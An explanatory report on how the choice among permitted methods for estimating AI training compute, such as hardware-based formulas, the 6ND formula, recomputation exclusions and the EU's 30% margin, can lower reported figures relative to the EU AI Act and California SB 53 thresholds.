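# How the choice among permitted estimation methods lowers reported AI training compute

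## Training compute, the thresholds that use it and the two ways to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Laws in the European Union and California impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of operations. Depending on the law, these developers must notify a regulator, publish documents or assess the model for serious risks. In the EU, developers estimate the number themselves and can choose among methods that sometimes give different results. For a model close to a threshold, the choice of method can therefore determine whether a duty applies, even when every number the developer states is true.

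### Operations, parameters and tokens

Most AI training uses floating-point numbers, the format in which computers handle fractions and very large or small values. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the NVIDIA A100, a chip built for this kind of work. The A100 has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format, so one A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The same chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the best-known legal threshold. Developers reach it in months by running thousands of chips at once.

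An AI model is mostly a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model does its task well. The training data is split into tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word; images and sound can also be split into tokens. Large language models have billions of parameters, and their developers train them on trillions of tokens.

Training repeats two computations. In the forward pass, the computer runs some tokens through the parameters to get a prediction, which for a language model is usually the next token. It then compares the prediction with the token that came next. In the backward pass, it calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, according to *Estimation*, the research organisation Epoch AI's guide to its database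 of AI models. After training, ordinary use of the model needs only forward passes.

### Why regulators count operations

Regulators can use training compute to decide which models to examine before public release. It can be estimated before a model is finished, because the developer has to plan and pay for the chips in advance, while tests of what a model can do require the finished model. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a high enough threshold exempts small firms and most university groups. Outsiders such as cloud companies can in principle check the amount of compute used without seeing the details of the model.

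Thresholds use training compute partly because it is loosely linked to capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces a comparison of 231 language models in which those with larger training runs predicted text more accurately. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a more practical reason, which is that training compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data into one figure, so a regulator can set one threshold instead of two.

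Compute thresholds have well-known weaknesses. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so the models that reach a fixed threshold become more capable over time. Refinements after the main training run can also improve capabilities substantially with little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such refinements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They conclude that a threshold should serve as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that better tests should determine which safeguards are needed. Such a filter can tolerate some inaccuracy, but someone still has to produce a compute figure for each model.

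### The main thresholds

The European Commission applies the EU's AI Act using two training-compute thresholds, the lower of which is 10^23 FLOP. A model above this threshold that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as a general-purpose AI model. Its provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that much compute.

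The higher threshold, set in the Act itself, is 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. This threshold also uses a broader total than the lower one, cumulative training compute, which includes activities such as generating synthetic training data as well as the training runs themselves.

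Erben and colleagues recommended raising the higher threshold to 10^26 because they thought 10^25 would cover too many older models. The threshold is still 10^25 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the Act as consolidated at 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending regulation that entered into force that day postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems but kept the original timetable for the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine providers who breach those duties since 2 August 2026.

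California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, set by SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes two tiers. Developers above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. Developers that meet only the compute threshold must provide a high-level transparency report. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used the same 10^26 figure.

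### The two formulas

There are two common ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the machines and the other from the model.

The hardware-based estimate multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak that the training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The Commission's guidelines give the example of an image-generating model, Model B, whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, or 720 million chip-seconds. Multiplying that by a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50% gives about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10^23.

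The architecture-based estimate ignores the chips and counts the operations that the model's design calls for. For many language models a short formula does the job:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

People usually write this as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens; the Commission writes 6PD. The 6 stands for two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The Commission's Model A is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a little under the lower EU threshold.

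A hardware-based estimate needs a log of which chips ran and for how long, while an architecture-based one needs the model's design and the size of its dataset. Which method specialists prefer depends largely on who is doing the estimating. Epoch AI, which mostly works from published information, prefers the architecture-based method, which counts operations, because an outsider usually has to guess the chips' utilisation. Erben and colleagues favour the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, works with any training technique, and lets a developer keep its model design and dataset size private.

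Erben and colleagues found that the two methods give similar results when all the inputs are known. They also cite an earlier comparison in which some inputs had to be guessed, where the methods usually agreed and never differed by more than a factor of two. These results are reassuring about the formulas, but they compare the methods only after someone has decided what to feed into each. They don't settle which operations belong to the model or which tokens to count.

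Erben and colleagues also stress that neither method yields the correct number of operations. For instance, the software that translates the model's code into chip instructions may rearrange the work and so change the count. Every reported figure is therefore an approximation, and a regulator has no exact total to compare it with.

### Who produces the figure

Under the Commission's guidelines, providers first estimate training compute before the start of the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities from a large amount of data. If the estimate is above 10^25, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing how they arrived at it. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep monitoring compute during training and record their assumptions, but they don't have to notify the Commission. The Commission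 therefore routinely receives a description of the method only when the estimate is above the threshold.

Outsiders can estimate training compute themselves, but not precisely enough to detect the effect of a developer's choice of method. Epoch AI's highest confidence grade, "Confident", means that the true value is probably within a factor of three of the recorded one. A developer's figure could be half of what another method would give and still fall well within that range.

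### Low figures that are not false

A reported figure can be too low for different reasons. A developer that trained on 13 trillion tokens but knowingly enters 6 trillion in the formula reports a false figure. If an engineer misread a log or copied the wrong peak speed from a data sheet, the low figure is an honest error, which the developer can correct once someone points it out. But a developer can also enter only true inputs, follow a permitted method, and report a lower figure than another permitted method would have given. It may have chosen that method to avoid a duty, or simply because its engineers already had the number.

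Checking the inputs to a compute estimate can reveal false reporting or mistakes, but not that the choice of a permitted method lowered the estimate, because the inputs are correct in that case. Any remedy would have to come from the rules about estimation methods.

The discretionary band measures how much the choice of method can change a model's reported training compute. It is the highest figure that permitted methods give for the model, divided by the lowest, so a band of 1 means that the choice makes no difference. The band differs from a margin of error, which describes uncertainty about a single quantity. A developer could be certain of every input and still have a wide band if the rules accept several ways of combining them.

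Suppose a developer trains a language model with 180 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose also that another permitted method gives half as much, 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so the discretionary band is 2. Under the higher figure, the developer must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk, but the presumption does not arise for the same model under the lower figure.

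If the permitted estimates of a model's training compute differ by at most a factor of 2, the choice of method can determine whether the model falls below the 10^25 FLOP threshold only when its highest permitted estimate is between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25. A model whose highest estimate is 9 × 10^24 is below the threshold under every method, and one whose highest estimate is 3 × 10^25 is above it even if that estimate is halved. If the estimates could differ by a larger factor, the result would depend on the method for more models.

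Under the EU's guidelines, a provider's estimate should be, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported value. A provider that reports 7.0 × 10^24 is therefore committed to a true value of at most 9.1 × 10^24, and one that reports 1.4 × 10^25 to a true value of at least 9.8 × 10^24. Because these ranges don't overlap, the twofold gap cannot come from rough estimation of one agreed quantity if the provider knows its own inputs. It must come from disagreement about what the quantity includes, and the rules permit it only to the extent that they leave that open.

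Heim and Koessler argue that the exact method of measuring compute is not critical, because compute for the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that reported half its actual compute would cross a threshold only about six months late. The argument is good for the leading companies, which passed 10^25 FLOP some time ago. Estimates in Erben and colleagues put Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The argument is weaker for a company that trains a model with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and has no plans for a larger one, since a low estimate could keep it below the 10^25 threshold permanently.

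In the EU, a model with a training compute figure above 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its provider brings evidence that it does not. The Commission can still designate a model below that figure on other criteria, but it has to find the model, gather the evidence and take a decision of its own.

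## What the rules let a developer choose

The EU's rules for estimating training compute are in paragraphs 117 to 125 of an annex to the European Commission's guidelines. They define what to count and limit how inaccurate the result may be, but let the provider choose the method. California's law defines which computation counts but has no rule on how to estimate it.

The guidelines don't bind providers. They set out the interpretation of the AI Act on which the Commission bases its enforcement, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider that makes a choice the guidelines rule out can therefore expect the Commission to object, and would have to persuade the Court that the Commission's interpretation is wrong.

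The European Commission published the text on 18 July 2025. Its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed no later version in May 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in April and July 2026 for guidelines on these models, but it describes the same 10^23 FLOP criterion, so it probably refers to the same document.

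### Two definitions of training compute

The Commission gives "training compute" two meanings. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To assess whether a model poses systemic risk, providers must use the cumulative total. Under Recital 111, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, this total covers activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset).

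Suppose a developer uses 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP for its training runs and another 1.1 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. The narrow figure is 9.2 × 10^24 and the cumulative figure is 1.03 × 10^25. Both are true, but the developer may compare only the cumulative figure with the 10^25 threshold.

The rules are less precise about what counts toward the cumulative total. The Commission considers a complete list unfeasible because techniques change too quickly. As a general rule, it wants providers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data and to train weights that a developer merges or reuses. Providers do not have to count the training of a teacher model, tests that only measure the model, research that helped only through what the staff learned from it, or recomputation (recalculating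 intermediate results to save memory).

The Commission says providers "need not" include these items, so a provider can count them or leave them out and still follow the guidelines. If a developer logs 1.2 × 10^25 operations, including 2.5 × 10^24 of recomputation, it can report either 1.2 × 10^25 or 9.5 × 10^24. Neither figure contains an error, but only the first is above the threshold.

The Commission also doesn't say explicitly whether training after a model's release counts toward the total. The recital covers activities before deployment, but the Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle and tells providers to monitor their compute throughout it.

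### Any method, within 30%

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their "best judgement", the result is accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate. They can track chip use or calculate compute from the model's architecture, "as appropriate to what is being estimated". The law firm Wilson Sonsini likewise concludes in *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* that the choice belongs to the provider.

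The words "as appropriate" limit the choice somewhat. The Commission offers the 6ND formula only for some large language models that use all their parameters for every token, so a provider that applied it to a very different design would have to explain why it fits. But the annex does not require a provider to use the same method for its next model, or to calculate both estimates and report the higher one.

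The annex is stricter about precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. The Commission requires providers to count all operations equally, even though chips can perform 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones. A developer that uses 1.2 × 10^25 8-bit operations in a training run must therefore count all of them, and cannot halve the total to 6 × 10^24 by arguing that each one is half as much work.

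The 30% margin is wider in one direction than in the other, because the Commission measures it from the reported figure. If R is the reported figure and T is the true one, T has to lie between 0.7R and 1.3R. For a known true value, the permitted reports are therefore:

T / 1.3 ≤ R ≤ T / 0.7

The lowest figure a developer could report within the margin is about 23% below the true value, and the highest is about 43% above it. Two such reports for the same run could differ by a factor of 1.3 / 0.7, or about 1.86.

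With the 30% margin, a developer could report a training run of 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP as about 9.92 × 10^24 (the true value divided by 1.3), which is below the threshold of 10^25. The largest run that the margin could keep from crossing the threshold is 1.3 × 10^25, reported as exactly 10^25, because the presumption of systemic risk applies only above that number. If the Commission had measured the 30% from the true value instead of the reported one, the limit would have been 1.43 × 10^25.

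The margin applies to the estimate as a whole. Without the word "overall", a provider might divide both its token count and its parameter count by 1.3, which would reduce the estimate for a run of 1.69 × 10^25 to 10^25.

But the margin can further reduce a figure that already leaves out some operations. Suppose a developer's chips performed 1.6 × 10^25 operations and a fifth of them were recomputation. Leaving those out gives 1.28 × 10^25, and dividing by 1.3 gives about 9.85 × 10^24. Leaving out recomputation plainly follows the guidelines, but dividing by 1.3 is much more doubtful if the developer knows the total.

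### Whether the low end is still "best judgement"

Read literally, the rules let a provider report the low end, because "best judgement" refers to whether the estimate is accurate within 30%. A provider that knows its run took 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP and reports 9.93 × 10^24 correctly believes that its figure is within that margin.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the reason for the margin. The Commission allows it because providers may struggle to get precise figures, for example when they estimate compute before training is complete. A provider with full logs of a finished run has much less difficulty. It would also have to document how it arrived at 9.93 × 10^24, and an accurate record would show that it started with a more accurate figure and divided it by 1.3.

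The Act itself is the bigger obstacle because it ties the presumption of systemic risk and the duty to notify to the computation used for training, whatever figure the provider records. The guidelines aren't binding, so they cannot raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A provider that knows its cumulative total is 1.29 × 10^25 therefore probably breaches the Act if it does not notify, even if its reported figure is within the margin.

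A provider that is really uncertain has a better argument. Suppose that before training it thinks the total is equally likely to be anywhere between 9.0 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. If it reports 9.9 × 10^24, the margin extends up to 1.287 × 10^25, so the report has about a 77% chance of being accurate enough. Reporting the midpoint, 1.15 × 10^25, would make that certain. The Commission doesn't say how confident a provider has to be, so the low figure might pass as best judgement.

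Even then, the low figure may not remove the duty to notify. The same provider thinks there is an 80% chance that the total will exceed 10^25. Under the guidelines, it may have to notify before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. That test seems to depend more on the chance of crossing than on the single figure the provider chose. If the provider doesn't notify at the start, it must do so once its monitoring shows that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The duties for models with systemic risk apply from the moment of crossing, so notifying late doesn't postpone them.

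A low figure can also help a provider whose model is above the threshold. If the provider contests the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25, so a figure of 1.1 × 10^25 makes a stronger case than 1.4 × 10^25.

A high estimate can also be useful. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A higher estimate for the original model therefore lets the second company use more compute before it reaches that limit.

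### What providers have to document

The European Commission expects providers to document their estimation method, assumptions and uncertainties. This is the main safeguard against a convenient choice of method, because a reader can see what the provider assumed and try an alternative. This safeguard works only if someone reads the document, and the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* do not include compute estimates for models below the threshold in the list of documents that providers submit.

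Providers must keep technical documentation that covers computational resources and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from this duty if they meet certain conditions, including that the model does not pose systemic risk. If such a provider estimates its compute at just under 10^25 FLOP, it may also be exempt from keeping the documentation that the Office would use to check the estimate. Under the guidelines, the provider should still record its method and assumptions, but the guidelines are not legally binding.

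The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, takes the requests as a sign that the Office expects companies to have checked by now whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Mondaq's account lists safety, security, outside evaluations, monitoring after release, copyright and summaries of training data as the subjects of the requests, but not methods of estimating compute.

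Such a request could still expose a convenient estimate. Providers risk fines for replies that are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. A correct compute figure can mislead if the provider omits that another method put the model over the threshold. It is hard to tell whether the Commission would pursue such a case. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office relies mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough.

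*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including claims about compute.

### Definitions in US law

California's SB 53 counts integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) as well as floating-point ones. Its total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The statute doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer that used 9.5 × 10^25 operations for training and 10^25 to generate private synthetic training data would have a cumulative total of 1.05 × 10^26 under the EU's definition, but on a plain reading of SB 53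 it could count only the 9.5 × 10^25 used for training and stay below California's threshold.

SB 53 prescribes no estimation method and no margin of error. A developer in California therefore has no 30% tolerance to rely on, but it also doesn't have to publish its compute figure or explain how it calculated it. The statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 2027, whether to update the definition. The department must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

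The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered some cheaper models distilled from them. Later amendments made the Act similar to California's law.

California's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" goes back to the 2023 US executive order, which left the technical details to the Department of Commerce. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had settled them.

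### The Frontier Model Forum's principles

The most detailed industry position comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute has no legal force, but a developer could point to it where a statute gives no rule. The Forum would prefer thresholds based on what models can do, but accepts compute as a stand-in until better tests are ready. It argues that developers need clear standards for measuring compute to make safety measures proportionate and consistent.

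The Forum considers the total number of operations the main driver of capability, so it agrees with the Commission that developers should count every numerical operation the same, whatever its precision. It also says developers should not count recomputation, because repeating operations to replace results that the chips could have kept in memory doesn't make the model more capable. The Commission says developers need not count recomputation, so only its wording lets them choose between two figures.

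The Forum wants the choice of method to depend on context. It considers a formula based on the model's architecture more precise and often preferable, but it also accepts multiplying the number of chip-days by the chip's peak speed. The second method leaves out utilisation, so it normally overestimates compute. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, it would give double the actual figure. This makes it a good first check, because if a model is below the threshold even when every chip is assumed to run at full speed, the developer doesn't need a more precise estimate.

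The Forum adds that developers can use the result of a first method, and the threshold itself, to decide whether a more precise calculation is worth the effort. This is sensible when the first method overestimates, but riskier when it could err in either direction, as a hardware-based estimate with an assumed utilisation can. A developer that gets 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP has no reason to calculate again, while one that gets 1.05 × 10^25 does, and can keep the second figure if it is lower. Over many models, this would push reported figures down even if no one stated a false number. The Forum gives no rule for what to report when two valid figures disagree.

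The Forum also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. For example, developers could ignore embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers) or the small component that decides which part of a mixture-of-experts model processes a token. A developer that left out 4.9% of a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would report 9.99 × 10^24. The allowance is much smaller than the Commission's margin, but it covers operations that the developer deliberately leaves out. In the EU, such omissions would have to fit within the overall 30%.

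The remaining principles concern which compute counts toward a model. The Forum would leave out versions and branches that the developer discarded. If a developer combines separately trained models and then trains them further together, it should count them as one model with all their compute. A chatbot and a safety filter that were never trained together count as two models, each with its own figure.

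When several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the Forum wants developers to report only the best one in a given period, such as six months, because assessing every variant would be expensive and add little information. "Best" can mean best on benchmarks or in the developer's view, so the reported variant need not be the one that took the most compute.

The Forum bases these principles on "expert consensus" and offers no measurements to support them. It also represents companies that would have to report. Still, its rule on recomputation would remove a choice the Commission leaves open.

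### Permitted, unclear and forbidden choices

For the EU, the table follows the Commission's interpretation of the Act.

| Choice | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating from chip use or from the architecture | Permitted in the EU | The guidelines leave the method to the provider |
| Changing the method from one model to the next | Permitted in the EU | The annex has no consistency rule |
| Leaving out recomputation and purely diagnostic tests | Permitted in the EU | Providers "need not" include them |
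| Using any reasonable estimation method | Permitted in California | SB 53 prescribes none |
| Reporting the low end of a range when the total is uncertain | Unclear in the EU | The Commission sets no confidence level, but a likely crossing may still require notification |
| Dividing a known total by 1.3 to get below 10^25 | Unclear under the guidelines, probably forbidden by the Act | The margin is for estimation difficulties, and the Act's threshold concerns the compute actually used |
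| Leaving out training after release | Unclear in the EU | The recital stops at deployment, but the Commission's idea of a lifecycle continues |
| Leaving out synthetic data generation | Unclear in California | SB 53 doesn't mention it |
| Comparing the narrow figure with the 10^25 threshold | Forbidden in the EU | That threshold uses the cumulative total |
| Counting 8-bit operations at a discount | Forbidden in the EU | All operations count equally |
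| Applying the 30% margin to each input separately | Forbidden in the EU | The margin covers the overall estimate |
| Keeping no record of the method and assumptions | Forbidden in the EU | The Commission expects providers to document both |

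## Estimating from hardware: chip peak, utilisation and time

A developer usually knows the number of chips in the hardware formula. The other three inputs, running time, peak speed and utilisation, leave more room for choice because utilisation is a percentage whose value depends on which hours and peak speed it refers to. For example, a chip that averages 400 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) runs at 40% of a 1,000 TFLOP/s peak or 20% of a 2,000 TFLOP/s peak. Either pair gives the right total, but multiplying the 1,000 TFLOP/s peak by 20% gives half of it, even though both numbers are true.

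A developer can therefore lower a hardware-based estimate by combining mismatched inputs, or by assuming a low utilisation instead of measuring it. The EU's 30% margin rules out the worst mismatches but leaves more room for low utilisation assumptions.

### Chips and time

The European Commission asks for the total duration of the chips' use, "achieved or expected". It doesn't say whether this includes hours when the chips were idle in a reserved cluster, or when training stopped because a chip failed. Including or excluding these hours gives the same estimate if utilisation is averaged over the same hours, and the Commission asks for an average "for the duration of use".

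Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much the choice of hours can matter. Pre-training of Beam, an open-weight language model, reached 21% utilisation while running steadily but averaged only 18% including restarts. If restarts took up 10 days of a 70-day run, 60 productive days at 21% and 70 total days at 18% would give the same result, while 60 days at 18% would give a figure 14% lower. The Commission's wording excludes that last combination, but the error would fall within the 30% margin, and a regulator would need the logs to notice it.

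Failures often have a smaller effect than this. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures every three hours lowered utilisation by about 1% when Meta trained Llama 3. After a failure, the developer restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats the steps since then. The Commission doesn't say whether the lost steps count towards training compute. A hardware-based estimate includes them unless the developer subtracts them.

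Before training, a provider has to predict the inputs. Suppose it reserves 8 million hours on H100s, which have a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s. At an expected utilisation of 40%, the estimate is 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP. At 35%, it is 9.97 × 10^24, just below the EU's higher threshold. Both percentages are within the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical for large training runs. But at lower utilisation, the chips need more hours to process the same data. A provider that lowers the expected utilisation without adding hours is in effect assuming that it will train on less data, which may be inconsistent with its own training plan.

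The guidelines also give developers some latitude when they use several types of chip. The Commission tells them to average the chips' peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type, and multiply the result by one average utilisation. This is exact only if all types achieve the same utilisation. Suppose half the chips are H100s at 45% utilisation and the other half are A100s, with a peak of 312 TFLOP/s, at 25%. Their actual average is about 262 TFLOP/s per chip, but the Commission's formula multiplies the average peak of 650.5 TFLOP/s by the average utilisation of 35%, which gives about 228, or 13% less. If the two utilisations were swapped, the formula would overstate the average. Developers could calculate each type separately, but the guidelines don't require it.

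### Peak speed

A chip has several peak speeds because it can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), by a group at NVIDIA, gives the H100's peak as 989 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, 1,978 for 8-bit numbers and 494.5 for TF32, a format that handles 32-bit numbers at reduced precision.

Data sheets often also list a "sparse" peak, which is twice the ordinary, "dense" one. A chip can reach the sparse peak only if half the parameters are zero in a fixed pattern that lets it skip them. Ordinary training is dense, so it can't reach this peak. The H100's sparse 16-bit peak is almost the same as its dense 8-bit peak, so the two are easy to confuse.

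Developers who publish utilisation usually state which peak they used. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, use the dense 16-bit peak even for training in an 8-bit format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does the same for 4-bit training. Utilisation can then exceed 100%, because the chips run faster than their 16-bit peak. Multiplying that utilisation by the 16-bit peak gives the right total, while using the 4-bit peak would count far too many operations.

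If a developer measures utilisation, the choice of peak makes no difference as long as it uses the same one in both places. If it assumes a utilisation, a peak half as high gives an estimate half as large. The Commission explains how to average peaks over types of chip, but not over number formats, although many training runs mix formats. Pedersen and colleagues use a blended peak for such runs:

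blended peak = total operations ÷ (8-bit operations / 8-bit peak + 16-bit operations / 16-bit peak)

Suppose a developer trains for 7 million H100-hours, performs 70% of the operations in 8-bit and the rest in 16-bit, and assumes 35% utilisation. Three peaks are then available:

| Peak | TFLOP/s | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Blended | 1,521 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit | 1,978 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

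When a chip runs operations in different number formats that can't be separated in the logs, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format, accepting that this may overestimate compute. Using the 16-bit peak seems to risk underestimating it, since an 8-bit operation counts as much as any other.

But the lowest estimate in the table may be correct. Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run on 6,144 chips that sometimes switched from mixed formats to 16-bit only. The number of operations per second stayed roughly the same, so utilisation was lower with mixed formats, which have a higher peak. A developer that applies the 35% utilisation of an earlier 16-bit run to the 8-bit peak may therefore count too many operations. If it hasn't measured utilisation, it can defend several different estimates.

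### What "GPU utilisation" means

The Commission's formula uses the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" but doesn't define it. Tools that monitor GPUs, the chips most developers train on, display a number with this name, but it measures the share of time the chip was running any program, rather than the share of its possible operations it performed. A chip can be busy 95% of the time while performing 40% of the operations it could. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) records GPU utilisation and model FLOP utilisation as separate measurements.

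In this example, a provider that entered the busy time would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.4. That is far outside the 30% margin, so the guidelines exclude this measure despite its name. Erben and colleagues add that busy time cannot be broken down by program when several share a chip. If a developer trains one model and runs another on the same chips, the busy time covers both.

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) and hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) both compare operations per second with the chips' peak. MFU counts only the operations the model's formula requires, while HFU counts every operation the chips performed, including repeated work.

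### Recomputation

Most of the repeated work is recomputation. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard most of them and run parts of the forward pass again.

Recomputing all activations adds a second forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter per token, so the chips perform about 8ND operations instead of 6ND. A run with an MFU of 36% then has an HFU of 48%.

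Tao and colleagues, who built their training software at the Allen Institute for AI, found that recomputing every block of the model reduced peak memory use by about a quarter and training speed by about a fifth. They do this for their larger models, which otherwise wouldn't fit on the chips.

The Commission's guidelines expressly allow providers to leave out recomputation, and the Frontier Model Forum says they should. Full recomputation accounts for a quarter of the operations, so leaving it out lowers an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 operations to 9.0 × 10^24, a discretionary band of 1.33. This is the clearest example of the Commission permitting a provider to lower a hardware-based estimate.

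The developer may deduct recomputation only once. An estimate that uses HFU includes recomputation, and multiplying the estimate by 6/8 removes it. An estimate that uses MFU already excludes recomputation, so multiplying by 6/8 would subtract operations that the developer never counted and give 4.5ND.

A regulator would struggle to check the deduction from hardware logs alone. Erben and colleagues point out that the hardware-based method cannot show which technique used which operations. Many developers recompute only some layers, so the right factor is between 6 and 8, and calculating it requires knowing the model's design and the training software's settings.

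### How MFU leads back to the architecture

Using MFU in the hardware formula has a more basic problem. To calculate MFU, a developer takes the number of operations per token from the model's architecture, multiplies it by the number of tokens processed per second, and divides by the combined peak of the chips:

MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s)

Now put this into the hardware formula:

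number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × MFU
= operations per token × tokens per second × seconds
= operations per token × tokens

The chips and their peak cancel out, and with six operations per parameter per token, the result is 6ND, the architecture-based estimate. The published formulas have the same structure. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI training systems, calculates the numerator from a model's parameter count and some details of its design. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses the relationship in reverse, dividing a model's operations by MFU to find how many operations the chips could have performed at full speed in the same time.

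A provider that reports both estimates and uses MFU for the hardware-based one has therefore calculated the same number twice. Agreement between the estimates confirms only that the provider multiplied correctly, because anything the architecture formula leaves out is missing from both.

Pedersen and colleagues examined one job with such an error. A team training a mixture-of-experts model on 288 chips reported an apparently excellent MFU of 54.27%. The software had assumed that parts of the model worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, but the model first compressed them to 512. The software therefore counted about three times too many operations, and the correct MFU was 18.45%. A hardware-based estimate using the reported MFU would have been about three times too high. A formula that missed part of a model would instead make the estimate too low.

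This weakens Erben and colleagues' argument that the hardware-based method works with any training technique, because they describe utilisation in terms of MFU, and someone has to adapt the MFU formula to each new design. It also affects their comparison of the two methods on 23 models, where the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. If some of the hardware-based estimates used published MFU, the two methods were not independent for those models, which would explain part of the agreement.

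Erben and colleagues suggest combining the two estimates with a harmonic mean, an average that is closer to the smaller number. For a hardware-based estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 and an architecture-based estimate of 1.2 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.95 × 10^24, while the ordinary average is 1.03 × 10^25. A developer that can lower only one estimate therefore benefits more than it would with an ordinary average. If the hardware-based estimate uses MFU, there is only one independent estimate.

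### Reading utilisation from the chip

Chips have built-in counters that record their activity, which makes an independent estimate possible. Pedersen and colleagues combine readings of how often the chip's matrix units are working and how fast its clock is running.

utilisation = share of cycles with matrix units working × (actual clock speed / maximum clock speed)

Matrix multiplication accounts for about 99.8% of the operations in a typical layer of a language model, so ignoring the parts of the chip that do other operations makes little difference. The calculation requires no information about the model.

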